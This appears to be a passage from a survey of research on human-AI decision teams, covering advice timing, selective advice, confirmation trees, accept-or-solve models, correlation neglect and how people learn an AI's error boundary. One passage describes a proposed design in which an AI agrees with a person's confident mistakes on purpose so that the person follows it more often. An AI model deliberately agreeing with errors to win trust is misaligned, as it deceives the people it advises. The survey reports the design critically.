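More recent experiments have also found that the timing of advice has little effect on overall accuracy. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a large group of online participants tried to spot deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered videos and images of people. Advice improved their performance, but it made no difference whether they received it immediately or after a first evaluation.

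*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested two other ways of delaying advice. In one experiment, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's prediction, and did so for 26.5% of face pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the prediction was shown immediately. They tended to follow the predictions they requested, whether right or wrong, and didn't request some correct predictions that would have helped.

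In another experiment, 86 participants judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with immediate advice and 40 with conditional advice. In the conditional version, they answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted their answer. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy. Participants scored 93.2% with conditional advice and about 92.3% with immediate advice, but the difference was not significant. The AI alone scored 92.5%.

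Conditional advice did change the mix of errors. Rejections of correct advice fell from 5.6% of all decisions to 4.0%, and acceptances of wrong advice fell from 2.1% to 0.9%. But in a further 1.9% of decisions, the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no prediction appeared to prompt a second look. Including these cases, participants shared the AI's mistake in 2.8% of decisions, more often than with immediate display.

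The paper concludes that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. This is a fair reading of the experiment with advice on request, although the improvement on wrong predictions was not significant. It doesn't fit the conditional experiment, where participants did better than with immediate display when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Each person saw only three wrong predictions per condition, so the worse performance when the AI was wrong needs to be replicated.

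### Selective advice

Always showing advice has drawbacks. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when people were free not to answer, those with AI advice admitted ignorance less often, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to override the AI, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without advice. An experiment that requires an answer would miss this effect.

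Another cost is the time and effort a person spends resolving a conflict between their own judgement and the AI's. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, call this the reconciliation cost, and note that experts who face too many conflicts may start to ignore the AI altogether. Their algorithm, TeamRules, learns a set of if-then rules that determine both what to recommend and when to recommend nothing. It chooses the rules that minimise

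Σᵢ [ p(aᵢ) · 1(ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ) + α · 1(ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ^H) ].

Here ŷᵢ is the AI's recommendation for case i, or the person's own answer yᵢ^H if the AI makes none. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The probability that this person would accept contradictory advice on this case is p(aᵢ), and α is the cost of one conflict, measured in wrong decisions. It follows that contradicting the person is worthwhile only if

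p(a) · [P(AI right) − P(person right)] > α.

Suppose that when a doctor and a classifier disagree about elderly patients, the classifier is right 80% of the time and the doctor 20%. If the doctor accepts 60% of the classifier's advice in these cases, showing it adds an average of 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36 correct decisions per disagreement. This exceeds a reconciliation cost of 0.2, so the system should show the advice. If the classifier is right in only 60% of disagreements about younger patients, the gain is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.12, and the system should withhold the advice. TeamRules also withholds advice that the person is more likely to reject than accept.

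The same reasoning applies to training: because only accepted advice affects the person's decision, the best advisor may be less accurate overall than a model trained for accuracy alone. To estimate p(a), the method needs a record of the person's decisions, confidence and responses to contradictory advice. Confidence is useful because people who are sure of their answer are less likely to change it.

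Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on three real datasets and two artificial ones, and it balanced accuracy and reconciliation cost better than other rule-based methods. But the people were simulated, so the tests can't show whether real experts would accept advice as the acceptance model predicts.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) analysed risk estimates from 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 criminal defendants. In one condition, a learned policy decided when to show workers the algorithm's estimate. The researchers could check each of the policy's choices against whether the algorithm's estimate or the worker's first estimate was more accurate. The conditional advice in the 2026 face-matching experiment follows a simpler rule. It shows the AI's suggestion whenever it disagrees with the person, without estimating the consequences of the disagreement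 or the chance that the person will accept the suggestion.

Selective display makes reliance harder to measure. Participants who know that advice appears only after a disagreement can infer from its absence that the AI agrees with them. Cases with advice also differ from those without it. In the face-matching experiment, people followed correct advice less often when it was shown conditionally, largely because they saw it only when they had already chosen the other answer.

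### Combining independent judgements

An organisation can also hide the AI's answer from the person and combine their answers afterwards. Berger and colleagues study the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person makes the final decision without seeing the AI's advice.

They compared the tree with ordinary advice by reanalysing ten existing datasets, which contained 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopies. The others covered the sentiment of beer and book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and the answer-first half of Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the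 pooled data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

A short calculation shows where the advantage comes from. Let p_H and p_AI be the accuracy of an unaided person and of the AI, and assume that everyone's errors are independent. The tree's accuracy is

p_H · p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI) · p_H + (1 − p_H)p_AI · p_H.

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person has to choose correctly, which happens with probability p_H. The accuracy of a person with advice is

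p_H · p_AI + p_H(1 − p_AI) · (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H)p_AI · HR,

where HR is the rate at which people who disagree with the AI accept its advice when it is right, and FAR the rate at which they accept it when it is wrong. The tree thus replaces a person's ability to judge the advice with a second person's ability to judge the case.

In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with correct AI advice accepted it only 34% of the time, while the tree's second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time. Advised people did better when the AI was wrong, rejecting its advice in 80% of disagreements, compared with 47% for the second person. But the AI was right in more of the disagreements. Those where it was right made up about 21% of all cases, and those where it was wrong about 13%. Compared with advising people directly, the tree therefore gains about 7.8 percentage points when the AI is right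 and loses about 4.3 when it is wrong. The net gain of 3.5 points is slightly below the pooled estimate, which comes from a separate statistical model.

People may accept little correct advice because they cannot tell it from wrong advice, or because they are reluctant to take any advice. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Discrimination is d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR) and response bias is c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The average rates above give a d′ of about 0.4, which is weak discrimination, and a c of about 0.6, which is a tendency to reject advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that both contribute to the low acceptance.

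Explanations did not remove the gap. Across 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answer, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the hotel-review study, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A second person was a poor tiebreaker there because people were nearly guessing, and participants would have done better to follow the AI more often.

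The tree has an advantage in this comparison because it uses more human labour. It needed a second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews, while the advice condition always used one person. A fairer test would give the advised person a second opinion too. The researchers also built the trees afterwards by pairing answers that people had given alone, so no participant knew that they were settling a dispute. A doctor who does know might take more care or try to guess which answer came from the AI.

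The second person's skill also matters. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, pairing someone with a top performer beat giving them AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. Pairing them with a weak performer was 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. A hospital could reserve its senior specialists for the disagreements, but only if one is available before the decision is due, which rules out the tree for many emergencies.

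The tree is also a poor choice where the AI's mistakes are especially harmful. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people given the AI's advice, and when the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody else looks at the case. The procedure suits questions with two possible answers, because with three or more the second person may give a third answer and leave the dispute unsettled. It doesn't suit suggestions such as treatment plans or draft reports, which the doctor needs to read before deciding.

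## The human decision: accept the suggestion or solve the task

In the simplest model of step S3, the person either accepts the AI's suggestion unchanged or solves the case themselves. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) worked out when a rational person would accept the suggestion, then trained classifiers to suit such a person.

### The threshold for accepting

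In this model, the suggestion consists of a label and a confidence p, the AI's stated probability that the label is right. A correct decision scores 1 and a mistake scores −β, where β is at least 1. Solving the case, unlike accepting the suggestion, also subtracts λ for time and effort.

| | Correct decision | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

A person who solves the case is right with probability a. If the AI's confidence is accurate, the expected rewards are:

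- **Accept:** p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β
- **Solve:** a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when the first is no smaller than the second. Cancelling −β from both and dividing by 1 + β gives

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

The difference in payoff between being right and being wrong is 1 + β, so a rational person will give up to λ/(1 + β) of accuracy to avoid the work.

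Suppose a doctor who works up a case in full is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), and the effort lowers utility by 0.2. If a mistake lowers utility by 1, the confidence threshold for accepting a suggestion is 0.9 − 0.2/2 = 0.80. If a mistake lowers it by 3, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.2/4 = 0.85. Saving the effort justifies losing 10 percentage points of accuracy in the first case but only 5 in the second. A suggestion with 82% confidence is therefore worth accepting in the first case (utility of 0.64, against 0.60 for solving) but not in the second (0.28 against 0.40).

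The threshold for accepting a suggestion never rises above the doctor's own accuracy of 90%, however serious mistakes become. As long as solving the task takes effort, a rational doctor accepts some suggestions that are less reliable than their own judgement.

### Why the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate

The doctor discards every suggestion with confidence below the threshold, so the AI's accuracy on those cases has no effect on the reward. In an example with two classifiers, both have accurate confidence, the penalty for a mistake is 1, and the doctor's threshold is 0.80.

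Classifier A has 95% confidence on 40 of every 100 patients and 75% on the other 60, so it is right about 83. Classifier B has 95% confidence on 60 patients and 60% on the other 40, so it is right about 81. With A, the doctor accepts 40 suggestions and works up the other 60 cases, and the team makes 92 correct decisions and 8 mistakes. Subtracting the mistakes and 12 points for effort from the correct decisions leaves a total reward of 72. With B, the doctor works up 40 cases, and the team makes 93 correct decisions and 7 mistakes. Effort takes away 8 points, so the total is 78. B is the better teammate despite its lower accuracy because it is reliable on more of the cases where the doctor will use it.

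The choice between A and B arises only because the classifier has limited flexibility, so improving A's confident predictions makes its other predictions worse. Without this tradeoff, a designer would have no reason to sacrifice accuracy.

### Training an AI for team utility

Designers usually train a classifier to minimise log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct answer shrinks. This penalty applies equally to every case, whether or not anyone will use the suggestion. Bansal and colleagues instead trained classifiers to maximise expected team utility. When the person accepts the suggestion, this utility is (1 + β)h_y − β, where h_y is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. When the person solves the task, the utility is a constant.

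The constant kept new classifiers from improving. Training makes small changes that improve the score, but small changes don't affect the score on a case that the person will solve anyway. New classifiers are unsure about nearly everything, so the person would solve nearly every case. The researchers had to start from classifiers already trained with log loss.

They compared the two kinds of training on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering German credit decisions, FICO credit risk, re-offending and deaths in hospital (the MIMIC dataset). They used a linear model and a small neural network on each dataset, for 12 comparisons in total. No people took part in the experiments, which assumed a user who was always right when solving the task (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the threshold was 0.75.

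Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but realised utility, the average reward from applying the payoff table to the actual outcomes, fell in nine, including all eight on real data. For the linear model on MIMIC, expected utility rose by 0.066 from 0.694, while realised utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765 and accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

The researchers checked whether the training algorithm had failed to find the optimum. They cut each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest expected utility. Expected utility then rose on all six datasets, but realised utility still fell on five, so the two measures rank classifiers differently.

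The formula for expected utility is part of the reason. Suppose the AI gives a label 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time. With β = 1, the team earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by accepting. But the measure scores these cases at 0.6 when the label is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, an average of only 0.36. If the AI reported 100% confidence with the same accuracy, the average score would rise to 0.6, although the team would earn no more. The formula therefore rewards exaggerated confidence, even though Bansal and colleagues describe expected utility as encouraging calibrated confidence.

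Expected utility can also make useful advice look worthless. Solving a case yielded 0.5 in these experiments, and the measure ranked a well-calibrated suggestion with 80% confidence below that, although accepting it would have yielded more. On the FICO data, the retrained linear classifier had low confidence on every case, so the person had to solve them all. Expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.500, but realised utility fell from 0.575 to 0.500. The researchers take the original classifier's low expected utility as a sign that some AI advice shouldn't be deployed. By realised utility, though, that classifier was worth deploying, because it did better than the person solving every case.

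The experiments don't show that training the AI for team performance has a practical benefit, even for a hypothetical user who follows the acceptance threshold exactly. The argument that the AI's accuracy matters only where people accept its suggestions does not depend on these results.

### How well the assumptions hold

The threshold assumes that the AI's confidence is calibrated. If a classifier reports 90% confidence on cases where it is right only 75% of the time, the doctor with a threshold of 0.80 will accept and earn 0.5 on average, instead of the 0.6 from solving. A person who notices the problem may rely on the features of the case instead, as drivers may learn to override Tesla's Autopilot in sun glare. Bansal and colleagues point out that the model can accommodate this. In that case, the person accepts whenever their mental model predicts that the AI is right, regardless of the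 AI's stated confidence.

Forming such a mental model is hard, even when the AI's errors follow a simple pattern. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, simulated an AI that was always right about some topics and always wrong about others. Fifty participants worked through nine teaching examples and wrote down a lesson from each. For each of 15 questions, they then chose whether to answer it themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Only half of the participants worked out the right lessons. They scored 62.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 53.5 for the rest, though they may also have been more careful to begin with.

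The second assumption is that the person is equally accurate on every case. Suppose the doctor is right for 95% of elderly patients but only 70% of young ones. With λ = 0.2 and β = 1, the threshold should be 0.85 for the elderly and 0.60 for the young. If the two groups are the same size, the doctor's average accuracy gives a single threshold of 0.725, which is wrong for both. Training an AI around that figure would prioritize the wrong cases.

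Accuracy also varies widely between people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored answers against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A threshold for accepting the AI's suggestions that suited the typical radiologist would have led the best ones to accept too often.

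The same experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people choose rationally. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Their performance improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but worsened when its prediction was uncertain. Under the accept-or-solve model, uncertain predictions should be harmless, because a rational person ignores them.

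Bansal and colleagues suggest repairing the rule by letting people accept with a probability below 1 when the AI's confidence is over the threshold. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) changes the rule more thoroughly. In its model, people keep their own answer whenever they feel confident. When they don't, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they feel confident, since those agreements build trust.

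Suppose a doctor is right on 60% of the cases where they feel unsure, and the AI is right on 90% of them. If the AI contradicts the doctor on 10% of the confident cases, the doctor follows it on 90% of the unsure ones and gets 87% of them right. If it contradicts the doctor on 40% of the confident cases, the doctor follows it less often on the unsure ones and gets only 78% of them right. The drop is the same whether or not those contradictions were correct. The best AI for this doctor would therefore agree with the doctor's confident mistakes, which the doctor would make anyway, so that the doctor follows it more often on the unsure cases.

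Amin and colleagues prove that a single model generally can't be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them, so they train one model for each job and switch between them. They report team accuracy up to 9% higher than with a standard AI and up to 6% higher than with a single AI trained for the team. They tested the approach in simulations and on a benchmark built from real people's accuracy and confidence, so the gains depend on people accepting advice as the model assumes. A doctor who learned that the system was agreeing on purpose might well stop trusting it.

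The last assumption is that people never blend the AI's view with their own, but the radiologists appear to have blended the two. When they saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%. Copying the AI on some cases and ignoring it on others could produce the same average, but a model in which radiologists weigh both views together reproduced the main patterns in the data.

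### Ignoring, adopting or integrating advice

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, add blending as a third option. The person first chooses how to treat the advice and only then reaches a decision:

- **Ignore:** u is the answer the person would give without the AI.
- **Adopt:** u is the AI's answer, h(x).
- **Integrate:** u is a new answer that draws on both the case and the advice.

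In the third option, a doctor might read the classifier's explanation, recheck the patient's record and reach a conclusion that differs from both the doctor's first judgment and the classifier's suggestion. This is much harder to model because the researcher has to specify how the person combines the two sources. Mozannar and colleagues left it for later work and studied only the choice between ignoring the suggestion and adopting it.

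The IntegrAI method looks for groups of similar cases in which people's usual choice to use or ignore the AI lowers accuracy. A language model then describes each group in plain words, such as clear highways at night, and a training session before the task teaches people which choice to make there.

The study tested the method on blurred road images, in which participants had to say whether there was a traffic light. People alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. Without the training session, people working with the AI scored 77.2% and pressed the button to use its answer in only 16.5% of cases. After the training session, they pressed it in 25.5% of cases and scored 82.6%, higher than either people or the AI alone. Each group had about 50 people, and the improvement over untrained teams was only just significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Still, it suggests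 that untrained teams had scored lower because participants chose poorly between ignoring the AI's answer and adopting it.

The session showed no such benefit in a second task, where GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions. Teams scored 75.0% without the session and 74.4% with it. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people alone, and it sometimes wrote in its one-sentence explanations that it didn't know. Participants could already tell from the explanation when to be careful, and a rule about types of question doesn't contain that information.

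### Counting the same evidence twice

People who integrate advice with their own judgment risk counting the same evidence twice, which can't happen in the accept-or-solve model. Suppose half of all patients of a certain kind return to hospital. A doctor reads one patient's record and puts the chance at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The classifier's estimate is also 75%. If the two used separate evidence, the doctor should multiply the odds, giving 9 to 1, or 90%. If both relied on the same three previous admissions, the chance is still 75%, and a doctor who moves to 90% has counted the admissions twice. Economists call this mistake of treating related sources of evidence as independent "correlation neglect".

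The February 2026 paper *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* builds a model around the mistake. The person estimates a number, such as how many days a patient will stay, and the loss is the squared error. The evidence consists of many small cues, and the person and the AI each see some of them. The overlap, s, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Each source's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. The precision is τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's.

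A rational person discounts the shared cues, so the AI's advice can never make them worse on average. A person who neglects the correlation weights each source by its precision as if all the cues were separate. Their expected loss is

1/T + 2sτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the loss if the evidence were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone.

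The AI's advice always lowers the person's loss if less than half of the AI's cues are shared. If more than half are shared, advice from a weak AI raises the loss, and advice helps only when τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2s − 1). As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than the person does with its help. The table gives the losses when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and 70% of the AI's cues are shared.

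| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | Person alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | Person with AI |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | AI alone |

Complementary performance is possible here only while the AI's precision is between 0.8 and about 1.06, and it would be impossible if more than 75% of the cues were shared. The model predicts that the AI will eventually do better alone, but this holds only if people never learn to allow for the overlap, as the model assumes.

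### Evidence on how people combine advice

The radiology experiment fits this account fairly well. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI's evidence and to their own, and whether they accounted for both coming largely from the same X-ray. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Too little weight alone can't explain why advice sometimes did harm, because a person who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and so gains from the advice. Treating the two as independent can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

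*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Bayesian model by the same team, found a different balance of errors. It adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions and let people give the AI's evidence more or less than its proper weight. The paper calls this weight "trust", although it describes what people do rather than their attitude. Giving the AI less weight can protect someone who ignores overlap completely. For that person, a weak AI starts to do harm when the overlap passes 50% if they give it full weight, but only above 75% if they give it half weight.

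They applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from one of two language models. In the 2,199 pairs of answers they analysed, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. Yet workers gave the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight a rational person would have. Workers helped by GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Those helped by the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% that model scored alone.

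The data ruled out complete correlation neglect, but could not show how far workers allowed for the overlap between their own information and the AI's, because the estimated overlap was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Double counting can do little harm at those levels. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray share far more information, which may be why double counting was visible in the radiology study but not in this one.

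The low weight on the AI is harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over as many as 50 attempts, but workers saw only one conversation and could not have known that figure. Some of their apparent lack of trust may therefore have been reasonable caution.

The researchers also simulated a rule for cases where worker and AI disagreed. It chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, even though it used information that the workers lacked. The workers could read Llama's answer and judge whether the reasoning made sense, which the rule couldn't do.

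## The reward: payoffs, feedback and learning where the AI fails

The reward in step S4 defines good performance, because the team's score is the sum of its rewards. The person also learns from it when to follow the AI. A doctor can't make much use of a threshold for accepting suggestions without knowing how often the classifier is right about patients like the current one. The payoffs therefore determine what is worth learning and how much each mistake made while learning lowers the team's score.

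### The box-sorting game

Bansal and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments on CAJA, an open-source online game they built to study this learning in isolation. Players work on an assembly line and decide whether each passing box is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which stands for solving the case without help and always gives the right answer.

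The game assigns the correct answers at random, so neither practice nor expertise helps players spot a defective box. All they can learn is when Marvin fails. Marvin may be wrong about every blue square, for example, and right about every other box. Players see features such as colour, shape and size, while Marvin also has information they can't see, such as the contents of the box.

| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
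|---|---|---|
| Accept | +$0.04 | −$0.16 |
| Compute | $0 | $0 |

Suppose Marvin is right about 80% of boxes. A player who always accepts earns an average of 0.8 × $0.04 − 0.2 × $0.16 = $0 a round, the same as a player who always computes. A player who knows the error boundary accepts only when Marvin is right, and earns 0.8 × $0.04 = $0.032 a round on average, or $4.80 over 150 rounds. A player's score therefore measures how well they know where Marvin fails.

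The table is a special case of the accept-or-solve model. If one unit of reward is 4 cents, a mistake costs four units (β = 4), solving costs the one unit that a correct decision earns (λ = 1), and solving always gives the right answer (a = 1). The threshold for accepting is then 1 − 1/5 = 0.80, which equals Marvin's accuracy, so a player who knows only that accuracy has no reason to prefer either button.

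Accepting a wrong recommendation loses 16 cents, while the other mistake, computing when Marvin was right, gives up only 4. Suppose Marvin fails on small circles, which are 20% of the boxes, and half of them are red. A player who avoids only the small red circles still accepts the other half, and earns $0.032 − 0.1 × $0.16 = $0.016 a round. If 40% of boxes are small, a player who avoids every small box earns 0.6 × $0.04 = $0.024 a round. The second player makes twice as many mistakes but earns 50% more.

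Such caution can also slow learning. Computing pays nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so the payoff alone doesn't show which he was. A player who computes every small box would have to compare the correct answers with Marvin's to discover that the small squares were safe.

### How players learned the error boundary

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each version of the game. They measured regret, the difference between what a player earned and what someone who knew the error boundary would have earned. Average regret fell as players gained experience. It was highest in early rounds and when Marvin was wrong, because players had not yet learned which recommendations to override.

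This learning can be slow and uneven, even when the rule has only two conditions. In one player's case, Marvin failed on all small circles. After losing money on a small red one, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its recommendations on blue ones. She later learned to override it on blue ones too, but then made another mistake on a red one. After that, she consistently overrode Marvin on small circles of either colour. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

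The researchers inferred these beliefs from players' choices. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) instead analyses 7,200 trials in which people were asked how accurate they thought the AI was as they gained experience.

Players scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of box, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since players had more possible rules to consider. But when Marvin failed on only one kind of box and the number of features stayed the same, scores rose as the rule gained conditions. The researchers suggest that this made the errors more specific. They had defined a complex boundary as one with more kinds of error or more conditions, but only more kinds of error predicted worse performance.

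Bansal and colleagues also varied how reliably the rule predicted Marvin's errors. The table adds the average payoff from accepting in each version.

| Error rate on boxes that fit the rule | Error rate on other boxes | Payoff from accepting, rule fits | Payoff from accepting, other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
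| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

The share of players choosing the best action rose over time to 100% when errors fell only on boxes that fitted the rule, but stayed close to 50% when errors also fell on boxes that did not.

The researchers conclude that people struggle to learn a boundary with errors on both sides, but the payoffs may also explain the result. In that version, even a player who knew the rule would earn an average of only 1 cent per accepted box and would still lose 16 cents on 15% of those boxes, so a player would give up very little by computing every answer instead. The experiment can't separate the difficulty of finding the rule from the weaker incentive to use it.

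### What happens when researchers remove the worst players

Bansal and colleagues removed workers who scored in the bottom quarter, to exclude people who had not taken the task seriously, a real problem on paid platforms. But some of those workers may have tried hard and never found the rule. The reported learning curves therefore describe only the top three-quarters of workers and can't show what share of people learn an AI's error boundary.

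The comparisons between versions are less vulnerable, provided the researchers removed the same share of players from each. But the removals may still have changed the size of the differences, because an easy version might lose all its unsuccessful players while a hard one keeps many of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by instead excluding people who fail an attention check that doesn't depend on how well they learn about the AI.

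*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reported how many people failed to learn from feedback. The study showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, participants saw which colour an AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was, then said whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. They saw whether they were correct after each of 50 rounds and earned one cent for each correct answer.

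The AI was right half the time, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed between four groups. In the reversed group, it was more likely to be right when its confidence was low. An ideal participant who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of cases correctly.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
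| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The reversed group's average combines the results of people who learned and people who did not. Li and Steyvers classed people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 rounds did not exceed 60%. Non-learners made up 44% of the reversed group and less than 15% of each other group. Removing the worst-performing quarter of each group would have reduced the share of non-learners to about 25% in the reversed group and to zero in the others.

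Li and Steyvers modelled how people learn from each outcome. Let p be the AI's stated confidence and q the person's own estimate that the AI is right. The model assumes that

log(q/(1 − q)) = b + w · log(p/(1 − p)).

The number b is the person's general tendency to believe the AI, and w is how strongly they treat its confidence as a sign of accuracy. After each round, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise, g − q, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

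- b increases by η_b · (g − q)
- w increases by η_w · (g − q) · log(p/(1 − p))

The learning rates η_b and η_w control the size of the changes, and they can differ between the AI's successes and its failures. An average participant began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, which means they gave the AI a 65% chance of being right when its confidence was 50%, and an 89% chance when it was 90%. Suppose both learning rates are 0.1 and a prediction with 90% confidence turns out to be wrong. The next time the AI is 90% confident, the person will put its chance of being right at 83%. A mistake at 50% confidence would change b but not w, because log(0.5/0.5) is zero, so people can learn what confidence means only from predictions at other confidence levels.

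The model matched 75% of participants' judgements. In the reversed group, the learners' w fell to an average of −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a warning. The non-learners' w ended near zero, so they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one.

### Learning how often the AI fails and where

People may notice that an AI makes many mistakes without working out which cases it gets wrong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

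Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids did not differ significantly by whether the failures had been on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents).

The bids responded only weakly to the failure rate. A participant who expected the same rate in the new tasks, and cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents depending on the failure rate. That is a fall of 20 cents, but actual bids fell by 6. This is a loose benchmark, because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted their ability to do so. An average bid also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails, because someone could bid more for diagrams they thought were safe and less for risky ones without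 changing their average.

Anthis and colleagues propose varying how easy the error pattern is to learn, as the CAJA experiments did with simpler tasks. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that move the errors

Once a person has learned where the AI fails, a software update can make that knowledge wrong. In the readmission example, the developer raises the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and may still follow its advice on those patients.

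Bansal and colleagues tested this in a 150-round version of CAJA. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The error boundary stayed the same for one group. A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for instance, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. The third group received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on boxes that Marvin had got right before.

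Players with the compatible update did better than players with no update, while those with the incompatible update did worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Performance dropped after the change and then settled again as players learned the new boundary.

The payoffs help to explain this result. For a player who knows the error boundary, the update raises average earnings from 3.2 to 3.4 cents a round, a total of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. A single wrong acceptance costs 16 cents. If all the new errors fall on boxes the player has learned to accept, a player who keeps using the old rule earns only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round. With a compatible update, the old rule would still earn 3.2 cents a round.

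The game therefore made an incompatible update very likely to hurt players at first. It was uncertain whether they would relearn quickly enough to recover the loss, and over 75 rounds they did not. They might have recovered it in a longer game, but the small accuracy gain would have made that slow. If a player earned 0.2 cents a round instead of 3.2 during 20 rounds of relearning, they would lose 60 cents and need another 300 rounds to earn it back. Recovery could be much faster with an update that improved accuracy more, or in a setting where mistakes carried a smaller penalty.

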